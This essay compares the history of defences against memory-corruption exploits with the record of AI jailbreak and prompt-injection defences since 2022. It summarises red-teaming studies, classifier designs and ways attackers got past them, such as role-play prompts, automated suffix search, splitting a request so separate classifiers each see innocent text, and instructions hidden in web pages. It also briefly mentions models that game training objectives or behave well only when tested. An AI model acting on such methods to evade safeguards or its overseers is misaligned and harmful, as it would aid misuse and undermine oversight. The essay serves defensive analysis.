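# What computer security history predicts for AI jailbreak defence

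## What is being compared, and who makes the comparison?

Jailbreaking an AI model means using prompts to get it to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Companies train chatbots such as ChatGPT to refuse certain requests, e.g. for help with building a weapon, but since 2022 users have kept finding wordings that get past the refusal. Computer security, the much older field of protecting software from attackers, has seen the same kind of contest for decades. Defenders never managed to stop every attack. Banks, hospitals and governments came to depend on the software anyway, and in a few areas design changes later made attacks rarer or more expensive. The question is whether to expect the same of AI safeguards.

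A safeguard is anything a developer adds to prevent misuse. Refusal training is the one most users encounter. Access rules, monitoring, account bans, and classifiers operate outside the model. Classifiers are separate AI systems that check a model's inputs or outputs and block those they classify as dangerous. A jailbreak may work on only one request, but a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, which makes it far more useful to someone who needs many answers.

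In software security, a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working attack that uses one or more vulnerabilities. Security people call a vulnerability a zero-day if attackers use it before the vendor has a fix.

Writers on AI often draw the comparison with one family of vulnerabilities, memory errors. A running program keeps its data in adjacent cells of memory. Suppose a programmer sets aside eight cells for a user's name, and the ninth records whether the user is an administrator, with 0 meaning no and anything else meaning yes. The programmer forgets to check the length of the name. A visitor enters nine characters, the program copies all nine, and the last one overwrites the ninth cell, so the program now treats the visitor as an administrator. Programmers call the eight cells a buffer and this error a buffer overflow.

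An overflow can have worse consequences than a false administrator. Computers keep a program's instructions in the same memory as its data, so an attacker can sometimes use the overflow to insert new instructions, according to a guide by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The languages C (1972) and C++ (1985) leave the length check to the programmer. A memory-safe language such as Java or Rust prevents memory errors by default, so that a program reads and writes only the memory it is entitled to. Rewriting a program in such a language is a structural change, because it removes a whole class of attack. A mitigation leaves the flaw in place and makes it harder to exploit.

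### Security against everything, or security at a price

A system has worst-case security if it withstands every possible attack, including those nobody has thought of yet. A single working attack therefore shows that a system is not secure in this sense.

The other standard is attack cost, meaning the money, time and skill that a working attack takes. Let *c* be the lowest cost of any attack in *S*, and *v* what the attacker stands to gain. When *c* exceeds *v*, a well-informed attacker has no reason to proceed, even though *S* is not empty. This is only a rough guide, since few attackers know both numbers and some put *v* very high. It does explain why defenders use defence in depth, the layering of several imperfect defences, because each layer adds to *c* if an attacker must get past all of them.

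Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) adopt the cost standard outright in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. They draw on Microsoft's experience of attacking AI products to find weaknesses before real attackers do, and they treat security as making attacks more expensive, with no guarantee that every attack will fail.

Some software can get close to the worst-case standard, but doing so is expensive. Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, cite an estimate of 15 to 50 bugs per 1,000 lines in ordinary professional code. On the figures they cite, NASA spent about $30 million a year on an application of 400,000 lines and got the rate down to 0.01 per 1,000. That is about four bugs, where ordinary code of the same length would have between 6,000 and 20,000, for $75 per line per year, which almost nobody pays. *Security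 Mindset*, written by a practitioner who has attacked and defended computer systems for a living since 2000, offers the guess that only a few non-trivial programs could survive a year of a million-dollar bug bounty (a standing reward for anyone who reports a flaw) without a payout. That guess amounts to an estimate of *c* for most of the world's software.

### Forecasting from past cases

Predicting from past cases is an established technique with a known weakness. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, takes it from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people planning a project focus on its details and end up too optimistic. They called this focus the inside view. Taking the outside view means ignoring the details and looking at how similar projects turned out.

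Kahneman's example is a team that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. When asked how long the work would take, its members wrote down estimates between 18 and 30 months. A colleague then asked one member, an expert on curricula, to recall comparable teams at the same stage. He answered that about 40 per cent had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. He had known this when he made his own estimate but had not used it. He also thought the present team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway, took eight years, and produced a curriculum that schools rarely used.

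Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a procedure called reference-class forecasting. The forecaster picks a set of similar past projects (the reference class), works out the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution. He had good reason to want a new method, because cost forecasts for rail projects were off by 44.7 per cent on average and cost forecasts for transport projects had not improved in 70 years. The British transport department and Treasury adopted the procedure for large transport projects in 2004.

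The forecast depends heavily on the first step, choosing a reference class. Flyvbjerg asks for a class broad enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough to be truly comparable, and meeting one requirement makes it harder to meet the other. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes the choice as "both art and science". To estimate the chance that a particular aircraft will crash, for example, one can count crashes among all aircraft, among aircraft of that make, or among those the same airline has flown in the last ten years. The rates differ, and calculating them doesn't settle which to use. Flyvbjerg admits that the choice gets harder with new and unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view may miss outcomes without precedent. Both concerns apply to AI safeguards.

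Computer security history may not supply a reference class for AI jailbreak defence. *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), an essay on forecasting, objects that looser kinds of reasoning benefit from the good reputation of reference-class forecasting. It describes an analogy as like a reference class with lower standards, meaning fewer cases and weaker similarities. By that test the security record is an analogy. Flyvbjerg could review several hundred transport forecasts, whereas memory corruption, browser exploits and malware make only three histories, all unfinished and from one industry. Three cases are too few to give a meaningful percentage. They can still suggest mechanisms, such as what made attacks easy in one decade and hard in another, and one can then check whether the same mechanisms are at work in AI.

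### Who draws the comparison

Williams-King and his co-authors, including the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, come closest to using the record this way. They draw six lessons from computer security, three of which concern attacks by users.

The first likens attacks on prompts to memory corruption. A chatbot receives its operator's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the user's text as one string, with no strict boundary between them. The user's text can therefore act as a command, much as an overlong name typed into a program can overwrite the program's own memory. The paper argues that without such a boundary, a defender cannot win the arms race and should build a different environment, as the designers of memory-safe languages did.

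Their second lesson compares the search for jailbreaks with the search for zero-days. Attackers stay ahead while a new attack takes far fewer resources than a new defence, so defenders have to change that ratio, usually by investing heavily up front. The next lesson is about retrofitting. Developers add most refusal training after a model has already learned from a huge amount of text, just as engineers tried to add security to the internet's routing system long after its design had settled. This added training cannot cover every input the model can respond to.

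The remaining lessons concern models that misbehave without any hostile user. A model that games its training objective resembles a network operator who announces false routes. A model that behaves well only when tested resembles malware that stays inactive when it detects an analyst's machine. For systems whose failure would be catastrophic, Williams-King and his colleagues want formal methods, which prove mathematically that a system meets its specification.

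Two predictions follow. Attackers "will continue to win this game until more principled defenses can be created", and it will be hard to keep control of a model over the long run with an objective that captures what people want. "Principled" here means safe by design. One candidate is to strictly separate instructions from data. A much more ambitious one is to have a model supply a proof that a proposed action is harmless, which a simple conventional program could then check. The paper acknowledges the obvious difficulty that such a proof would have to refer to things like human intentions, which are hard to put into mathematics.

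The paper's evidence for the first prediction all dates from 2024 or earlier. The paper points out that bloggers maintain lists of working jailbreaks, and that a comparison of nine attacks with four defences found the defences "generally ineffective". It also reports that a single stock phrase defeated the system prompts of OpenAI's leading models for 22 months. That figure rests on an entry in an online encyclopedia of memes and a news story, and it concerns instructions set by a chatbot's operator, not refusals of dangerous requests.

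The larger problem is that the paper does not define winning. If attackers win whenever anyone can find a jailbreak, the prediction is that worst-case security will fail, and the history of memory errors strongly supports it. Whether jailbreaks will stay easy to find and how much damage they will do are separate questions. The paper cites the long struggle over memory errors as evidence that defences fail, but does not discuss how the software still managed to serve its users.

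Williams-King and colleagues also borrow from Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has spent years breaking other people's defences for machine-learning systems. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini (2024) used an example from image recognition, not software, to warn alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. About ten years earlier, researchers had found that they could alter a photograph of a cat so slightly that no human would notice, yet a leading model that had labelled it a tabby with 88 per cent confidence would now label it guacamole with 99 per cent confidence. More than 9,000 papers followed. On one standard set of images, the best accuracy under attack seemed in 2020 to be climbing steadily, but then it flattened out.

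Carlini also showed how unreliable the published defences were. With one defence, presented that year at a leading security conference, the model classified 92 per cent of images correctly when it was not under attack. Carlini changed one character in the attack that the defence's own paper had used to test it, and accuracy fell to 5 per cent.

Carlini argued that image recognition was the easy case. Researchers can search an image model for failures automatically, using the same mathematics that trained it, whereas no such method exists for an ordinary compiled program. Language models are also hard to search because nobody can write a formula that equals 1 whenever a reply explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. Carlini thought he could tell within two days whether a defence for an image model worked, and he did not think anyone knew how to do the same for a language model. He granted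 that text offers an attacker far fewer possible inputs than images do, so defending a language model may be easier even if checking the defence is harder.

He allowed that his field may have set itself too hard a problem, because it gave the attacker complete access to the model and the freedom to alter any pixel. He advised his listeners to choose problems that do not include that one. A company that sells access to a chatbot can already take some of this advice, since outsiders see only the replies and the company can close their accounts. The publisher of an open-weight model cannot, because anyone can download and alter the model's parameters.

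Other security practitioners have written for the same audience, usually about a "security mindset". Arbital's *AI safety mindset* mainly borrows the habit of assuming an intelligent adversary who looks for any flaw. *Security Mindset* adds cases from its author's career. For several years he tested the same organisation's website and reported the same vulnerability every time, because the client kept writing filters against the last attack string and never repaired the cause. He calls such blacklists useless but still recommends making them, because the industry needed a great many examples before anyone saw what the right repair looked like. He estimates that for about 80 per cent of web vulnerabilities, he found ways to make the whole class of flaw impossible. Buffer overflows, for instance, disappeared from web applications once developers no longer had direct access to memory.

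He infers from this record that humanity should expect "total annihilation" by default from a misaligned superintelligence. That inference is about a system that outwits everyone and a failure that nobody can repair. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, a similar essay, quotes the view that one rule for such systems, never to face a superhuman adversary, has no strong analogue in computer security. Jailbreaks mostly involve human adversaries, and a company can usually repair its safeguards after one. The post's 80 per cent figure is more useful than his inference for the question of misuse, although it rests on one person's recollection.

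The comparisons so far differ partly because the problems differ, but people also disagree about what a single problem, prompt injection, resembles. In prompt injection, a close relative of jailbreaking, a third party hides instructions in material that a model reads for its user, such as a web page or an email. (Williams-King and his colleagues also use the term for attacks by users.) Bullwinkel and his co-authors compare it with buffer overflows and are hopeful that it will decline in the same way. Many web developers instead compare it with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare because of a fix that keeps commands and data separate.

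David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because language models may never allow an equivalent repair. In the same month, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compared the problem to online scams, which nobody expects to eliminate, and aimed to keep raising the cost of an attack. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objected that scams exploit human weakness, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in the models' architecture.

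Yet the practical advice is similar. David C tells designers to use conventional safeguards outside the model to limit what a deceived system can do. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) gives nearly the same advice, using the example of an employer who caps the refunds a customer-service worker can give because some callers will probably fool the worker. This agreement deserves more weight than either forecast because it does not depend on which comparison is right. The advice applies only partly to jailbreaks, where the harm may lie in the answer itself, which limits on the system's actions would not prevent.

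## How well have jailbreak defences held since 2022?

When a model's answer could itself cause harm, the developer depends on safeguards that control what the model tells users. These safeguards now have a track record of almost four years. Researchers measure them either by the share of attacks that succeed or by the effort needed to find a successful attack. The two measures can give different results, because a defence that attackers always break eventually may still take ten times as long to break as the one before it.

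### Early attacks and the defences that failed

The first jailbreaks took no technical skill. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, users were sharing prompts that asked the model to play a character without rules, or that presented a forbidden request as part of a story. Wei and colleagues suggested in 2023 that such prompts work because models are trained both to follow instructions and to refuse dangerous ones, and a prompt can bring these two aims into conflict. They also suggested that a request in an unusual form may fall outside what refusal training covered.

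Some developers responded to jailbreaks by adding instructions to the system prompt. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), attackers quickly learned to write prompts that cancelled the developers' instructions.

Automated attacks followed in 2023, when Zou and colleagues wrote a program that searched for strings of text that made a model comply when added to a request. The search ran for 500 rounds and tried 512 candidates in each, about 256,000 trials for one short string. According to Nasr and colleagues, automatic search never became as successful against language models as it had been against image models, despite researchers' hopes. The programs are slow and need a lot of tuning, and skilled people working by trial and error routinely do better.

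These results all come from before 2025 and concern models that companies have since replaced. They matter now mainly for what they show about how researchers tested defences at the time. Many took a fixed list of jailbreaks that had worked on an earlier model, ran it against their new defence, and reported that almost nothing got through. Others used an off-the-shelf attack program with a small computing budget and did not adapt it to the defence they were testing.

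In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, retested 12 published defences with attackers who adapted to each one. Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks and others prompt injection. For each, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to break it. The methods included automated search, a language model trained to write better attacks, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. The original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero for most of the 12 defences. The new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

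Nasr and colleagues tested worst-case security. They gave their attackers ample computing power and explicitly did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. They also tested each defence alone, whereas companies usually run several together. Carlini had shown for image models that a defence's own published figures deserve little trust until someone has tried hard to break it, and this study supports the same conclusion for language models.

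### Classifiers outside the model

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a different kind of defence in early 2025. Its Constitutional Classifiers screen both the user's messages and the model's replies, and leave the model's refusal training unchanged. Anthropic trains the classifiers on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of what is and is not acceptable.

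Sharma and colleagues (2025) reported two tests of classifiers designed to block jailbreaks. In one, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to find a universal jailbreak, and none found one that worked on all the test questions. In a separate automated test, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. They increased compute by about 24 per cent, and the system refused 0.38 per cent of real traffic. Most of the refused requests were probably harmless, since few people ask a chatbot about weapons.

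Anthropic published a successor in January 2026, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first attacked the older design, in which one classifier saw only the question and another saw only the answer. They found that an attacker could exploit this split by making each half look innocent. Their replacement reads the answer together with the question.

Reading everything twice takes a lot of compute, so the final version starts with a probe, a very simple calculation on the numbers the model produces internally while it writes. The model computes those numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no compute. The probe passed about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a full classifier, and the system combined their scores to decide whether to block.

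The testers, whom Anthropic paid through a bounty programme, had to find a single strategy that would get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An automated grader counted an answer if it contained at least half as much harmful detail as the answer from a model without safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues called an attack high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the questions and universal if it got answers to all eight.

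| Design | High-risk attacks found | Queries by testers | Of which universal | Compute (older design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, question and answer read separately | 13 | 695,000 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 2 | 226,000 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, costly one for suspicious cases | 5 | 569,000 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
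| Probe first, then classifier and probe together | 1 | 198,000 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is large and credible, but the evidence for greater robustness rests on very few attacks. At the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced between three and four high-risk attacks. The testers found one, a difference that chance could explain. The time attacks took also suggests greater robustness, but this evidence is no stronger. The testers estimated that the four universal jailbreaks of the older design took an average of 27 hours each. The one against the second design took 100 hours, and the single high-risk attack on the final version took 30. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on that final version.

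Cunningham and colleagues compare their system's refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent of the system from early 2025. But the older design they attacked had a rate of 0.073 per cent, so much of the improvement had come earlier.

According to a footnote, the zero in the third row of the table excludes expert attackers outside the bounty programme, who found universal jailbreaks for that design using substantial effort and automated tools. Bounty hunters are therefore a weaker test than the best available attackers, and the zero in the last row may also depend on who the attackers were.

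### How long experts need

Some of the best available attackers work for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, often before release. Its testers look for universal jailbreaks, and the hours they need directly measure how much effort an attack takes.

A jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in the first half of 2026, took six hours to develop. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not check whether the final version held because the version it received had a configuration problem.

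OpenAI put far more effort into defending its next model, GPT-5.6. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published with the model on 9 July, the company spent more than 700,000 hours of computing time on high-end AI chips searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. It also added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can interrupt an answer, and it runs other systems that look for suspicious patterns across many conversations.

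Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's blog post, summarises the card's account of AISI's testing. AISI still found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of tests before launch, and developed some within hours. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, and the jailbroken model seemed to perform as well as ever on public tests of hacking skill. OpenAI said it had reproduced and blocked the specific attacks AISI reported.

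AISI's results show that a universal cyber jailbreak of a leading model in 2026 took a skilled team hours or days. They don't show whether the task got harder between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, because AISI reported a number of hours for the first and only "within hours" for the second. AISI's six hours also can't be compared directly with the 27 to 100 hours in Anthropic's programme. Anthropic's testers were bounty hunters asking about weapons of mass destruction, while AISI's were specialists asking for help with hacking, where a safeguard has to allow a great deal of legitimate security work.

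### The same attacks on several companies' models

Anthropic and OpenAI each report on their own safeguards using their own methods, so their results are of little use for comparing companies. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, ran one set of attacks against several companies' models in June and July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and results.

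The team began with 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced attacker put together another 500 by hand from the blocks that tend to work. The attacker did not tailor the 500 to any particular model.

The test used 360 requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical questions that specialists had reviewed to make sure the information itself was dangerous, whatever reason the user gave. The other half openly stated a harmful purpose.

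Testing every combination on every request would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues filtered them in three stages. A combination first had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests in a domain, then on at least 12 of 24 new ones. Those that passed were tested on all 72 requests, and any that worked on at least 54 (75 per cent) counted as a universal jailbreak. This test is looser than Anthropic's, which required an answer to every question, but stricter in that it used 72 questions instead of eight.

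| Model (company) | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | none found; over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | none found; over $14,200 |

More than three quarters of the expert's combinations were universal against Grok 4.5 in at least one domain. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the previous flagships of Anthropic and OpenAI, also withstood every attack.

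The $58 figure for Grok is what the team spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one, but has to run more tests to be sure that it is reliable. Timm and colleagues estimate that an attacker who screens combinations cheaply and then confirms the promising ones would spend $102 to $206 on Grok, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 on Gemini. These ranges leave out biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. Changing the assumptions changed the estimates but never the order of the models.

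*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's public announcement, overstates the result when it says $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain. A jailbreak counted if it was universal in a single domain, and most of the random jailbreaks worked in only one.

The $14,200 comes from a statistical argument. If a fraction *p* of all combinations were universal jailbreaks, the chance that *n* random combinations all fail would be (1 − *p*)^*n*, which drops below 5 per cent once *p* exceeds roughly 3/*n*. After 1,000 failures, one can therefore be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 combinations work. The lower bound in the table is the price of testing that many. It applies only to combinations of these building blocks, and another kind of attack could cost much less.

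The zeros for biology are less certain than the others. An automated grader decided whether each attack had worked, and when the team checked it against human judgement on 600 examples, it had missed about a third of the real successes in biology. These errors could have hidden universal jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that worked on all 72 requests would score only about 67 per cent, and fail the test, if the grader missed a third of its successes. The misses cannot be spread that evenly across all jailbreaks, because the grader also missed 27 per cent of successes in explosives, where the team still found universal jailbreaks. Grading errors are much less likely to explain the results for Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol in every domain, given how far apart the models were.

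### Why the leaderboard gives only a floor

Timm and colleagues present their test as a minimum standard. A model that fails is easy to jailbreak with techniques that other companies already block, but passing shows only that a model withstood a fixed set of known techniques.

The main omission is attacks that learn from the model's responses. The team left these out because running them at this scale would have cost too much, and it acknowledges that they work best against the models on which fixed attacks stall. *The Attacker Moves Second* found the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks, so a zero here is unsurprising.

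AISI's testers made a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, but FAR.AI found none in late June or early July. OpenAI may have blocked that jailbreak in between. AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol in each round of testing before launch, while FAR.AI found none in the week of 13 July. On 3 August, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reported that a universal jailbreak had got Sol to help with cyberattacks. Gleave runs FAR.AI and co-wrote the leaderboard, so he clearly does not take its zero for Sol as proof of security. The US government suspended access to Claude Fable 5 within days of launch over an alleged jailbreak that worked only on a narrow range of cyber tasks.

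Attackers willing to search for weaknesses in a live system can also get past layered defences, including classifiers like Anthropic's. The leaderboard prices are best read as what the easiest attacks cost someone who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and they are not comparable with what buyers pay for software exploits.

### Does a jailbroken model still work?

Jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse, because they disguise the request so heavily that the model has trouble with the task itself. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax. Cunningham and colleagues measured it on Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, with a set of hard science questions. The model scored 74.2 per cent normally, but 49 and 32.3 per cent under two of the jailbreaks that had defeated the older classifiers. An attacker who gets wrong answers gains much less than a jailbreak's success rate suggests.

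The jailbreak tax, the loss of ability that a jailbreak causes, is smaller for newer models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models of increasing ability. Most of the jailbreaks came from bounty hunters and government testers who had used them against real safeguards. Because researchers are reluctant to publish tests of dangerous skills such as bomb-making, the study used five sets of multiple-choice questions on biology and other sciences. For each jailbreak, the team tried ten ways of phrasing the question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

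Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1 per cent of its normal score. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7 per cent when it could reason at length before answering. Stronger models seem to handle the disguise more easily, which leaves them more capacity for the question. The jailbreaks that were hardest to understand lowered weak models' scores the most. In the transcripts the team reviewed, how well a model understood the request strongly predicted how well it answered.

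The jailbreak tax was nearly twice as large on questions that required several steps of reasoning as on questions of plain recall, at 21.8 against 12 per cent across all models. In a preliminary experiment on a task with many steps, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by about 40 per cent. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on the tax when they argue that a model is safe, which is sensible for questions and answers. Timm and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the tax disappears as models improve, but the 40 per cent figure does not support that. The tax may still be considerable for work that takes many steps, such as building a weapon, though AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 apparently reduced performance little even on long hacking tasks.

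### What has improved and what has not

Attackers now have to work harder against the best-defended models. Combinations of public techniques, which developed from the early role-play prompts, no longer produce universal jailbreaks of recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Timm and colleagues attribute this to more than a year of work on layered safeguards at both companies. The defences have also become cheaper to run, and those against misuse for weapons of mass destruction rarely get in the way of ordinary users.

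Much of the gain seems to come from classifiers and other safeguards outside the model. OpenAI also tests its models without these safeguards, using difficult conversations that its testers devised. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well on this test as GPT-5.5. OpenAI warns that the results are only a rough guide, but they don't suggest that refusal training alone has recently become much harder to defeat.

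Cyber safeguards still inconvenience users considerably. OpenAI says that its safeguards for Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones, but admits that they create friction for people with harmless requests, whom it lets retry a blocked prompt on a weaker model. Few users need detailed answers about nerve agents, but programmers and security staff ask every day for help that an intruder would also want, so the low refusal rates in Anthropic's study may be hard to match in cybersecurity.

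Skilled attackers with time and tools have kept getting past the defences. No published test shows a leading model holding out for long against a team like AISI's, although Anthropic's latest classifiers survived 1,736 hours of bounty hunting. The public record probably omits many successful attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks require secrecy from participants, and that Anthropic's secrecy requirement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed.

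Jailbreak defences still differ greatly between companies. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper wrote to the safety address of SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, to report a universal jailbreak, and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Nine months later Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to jailbreak on FAR.AI's list, and anyone whom Claude or GPT refuses can still ask it.

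## Why did memory-corruption attacks survive thirty years of defences?

Defences against memory errors have a much longer record than jailbreak defences, going back to the late 1980s. Several times, engineers introduced a defence, attackers found a way past it, and engineers added another. Szekeres, Payer and colleagues surveyed this history in *SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (2013) and found that attackers could defeat every protection then in wide use. They also described a protection that stops all such attacks, and explained why nobody had adopted it.

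### From the Morris worm to a published recipe

On the evening of 2 November 1988, someone released the Morris worm, a program that broke into Unix machines and copied itself from one to the next. It reached thousands of machines and disrupted work and internet connections for many days. Spafford, in *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, calls it the first major network-wide attack on computers. One way it broke in was through a buffer overflow in a small network service.

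Such overflows are dangerous because they can change which code a C program runs next. When a program calls a function (a self-contained piece of its code), it saves the address at which to resume once the function has finished. This return address is kept on the stack, an area of memory that also holds the function's buffers, so an overlong input can run past the end of a buffer and overwrite the return address. In the classic attack, the input also contained the attacker's own instructions and the new return address pointed to them, so the program ran the attacker's code as soon as the function ended.

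In 1996 the hacker magazine *Phrack* published "Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit", a step-by-step guide to exploiting stack buffer overflows. *StackGuard* (Cowan, Pu et al., 1998) reported that cookbook descriptions had made such exploits quite easy to build. An attacker only had to find a badly protected buffer in a privileged program, and people had reported hundreds of these exploits in the preceding years. Vendors patched each program after someone found its flaw. The paper partly blamed this piecemeal approach for the attacks' continued success, because each patch fixed one flaw in one program while C programmers kept introducing new ones.

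### Canaries

Cowan's team offered StackGuard as an alternative that doesn't require anyone to find the flaws first. It changes the compiler, the tool that translates source code into machine instructions, so that compiled programs put a random number beside each return address and check the number before using the address. An overflow that runs from a buffer up to the return address overwrites the number on the way, and the program then halts. The team called the number a canary, after the birds that Welsh miners took underground.

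The defence works only if nothing can change the return address without also changing the canary. Cowan and colleagues stated this assumption and knew it was false in general, because a program can write through a pointer (a stored memory address), and a corrupted pointer can point to any cell. They argued that it held for overflows, which fill cells one after another.

Cowan and his co-authors tried published exploits on eight programs. Each exploit gave the attacker a command line on the unprotected machine, usually with complete control. After the team recompiled the programs with canaries, all eight exploits failed, including two against flaws that became known only after StackGuard was built. The team then adjusted two exploits that had never relied on changing the return address, and both succeeded. One changed a different stored address, which the program would later use to call a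 function, and the other changed data in another part of memory. The team still wrote that StackGuard "virtually eliminates" buffer overflow vulnerabilities.

Readers of Bugtraq, a mailing list on security flaws, had raised the problem before the team presented its paper. Newsham (1997), in *Re: StackGuard*, pointed out that an attacker could overwrite something other than the return address, such as a command the program was about to run. A program might also reveal its canary. He wanted programmers to fix the original errors, and granted only that such defences "buy time until attackers get more sophisticated".

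Cowan (1997) expected vendors to keep shipping buggy code for quite some time. He argued that the canary would be hard to guess because the attacker has to make every guess on the victim's machine, rather than trying billions offline, and a wrong guess ends the program, which restarts with new canaries. When a critic pressed him, he admitted that the first release took its randomness from the time of day and needed a better source.

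Canaries came into wide use because they usually slow a program by less than 1 per cent and cause no compatibility problems. Attackers meanwhile moved to targets that canaries don't cover. Szekeres and colleagues list six exploits for flaws from 2011 and 2012, and all six took control through an address that the program used to call a function, which a canary beside the return address doesn't protect.

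Cowan's team also had a stronger version, which made each return address read-only while its function was running. It defeated one of the two adjusted exploits and had no effect on the other. Its main drawback was speed. An unprotected compiler took 1.8 seconds to compile a small program. The same compiler took 2.0 seconds with canaries, and 5.8 or 96 seconds with the stronger version, depending on which of its two forms was used. The team therefore suggested running programs with canaries and switching to the stronger version only after an attack. Anthropic's probe similarly saves compute by passing only suspicious traffic to a full classifier.

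### Attacks that need no new code

The classic attack works only if the computer runs the attacker's input as instructions. An operating system can prevent this by marking each region of memory as either writable or executable, never both, so that whatever an attacker writes to memory cannot run. This slowed down the common processors of 2004, which had no built-in way to mark small regions as non-executable. Chip makers added one, and by 2013 the protection caused almost no slowdown.

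Non-executable memory stops attackers from running code they have injected. In August 1997 Solar Designer, the pseudonymous author of a Linux patch that makes the stack non-executable, published an attack that needs no injected code. The attacker supplies a false return address that points to a function in the standard C library, which almost every Unix program loads and which includes a function for running system commands.

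In 2007 Hovav Shacham extended the idea by showing that an attacker doesn't need whole functions and can chain together tiny fragments of existing code. A large library usually contains enough fragments for any computation, so removing a few dangerous functions doesn't help. By 2011 researchers had software that built such chains automatically. Szekeres and colleagues conclude that no policy can stop an attack at this last step, because the processor is running valid code that was already there.

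Williams-King and colleagues want AI models to have a boundary between instructions and data. Non-executable memory provides much of this boundary for ordinary programs, but attackers still got through because data such as return addresses determines which instructions run next. Similarly, a chatbot that never treated a user's text as its operator's instructions would still have to let that text influence its answer.

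Browsers also made the boundary hard to enforce, because they translate a web page's scripts into machine code while the page is open and so must briefly write to memory that will hold code.

### What a wrong guess costs

An attacker who reuses existing code has to know where it is in memory. Address randomisation, which the PaX project developed for Linux around 2001, loads the parts of a program at random positions each time it starts. This protects the program as long as the attacker cannot guess or discover the positions.

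In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* (2004), Shacham, Page and colleagues tested how hard the guessing was. Most computers of the time used addresses of 32 bits, or binary digits. Twelve of these give the position within a page, a block of memory that the system handles as a unit, and PaX left the top four unchanged so that programs could still use large stretches of memory. That left 16 bits to randomise, so the library could be in any of 2^16 = 65,536 positions.

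The team attacked an Apache web server to which it had added a flaw modelled on a real one. Apache handles requests in child processes. A wrong guess crashed one child, but Apache started another with the same memory layout, so the attacker could try each position in turn. With *N* equally likely positions, this takes (*N* + 1)/2 guesses on average, here about 32,768. Over ten runs the attack took 216 seconds on average, or about 152 guesses a second.

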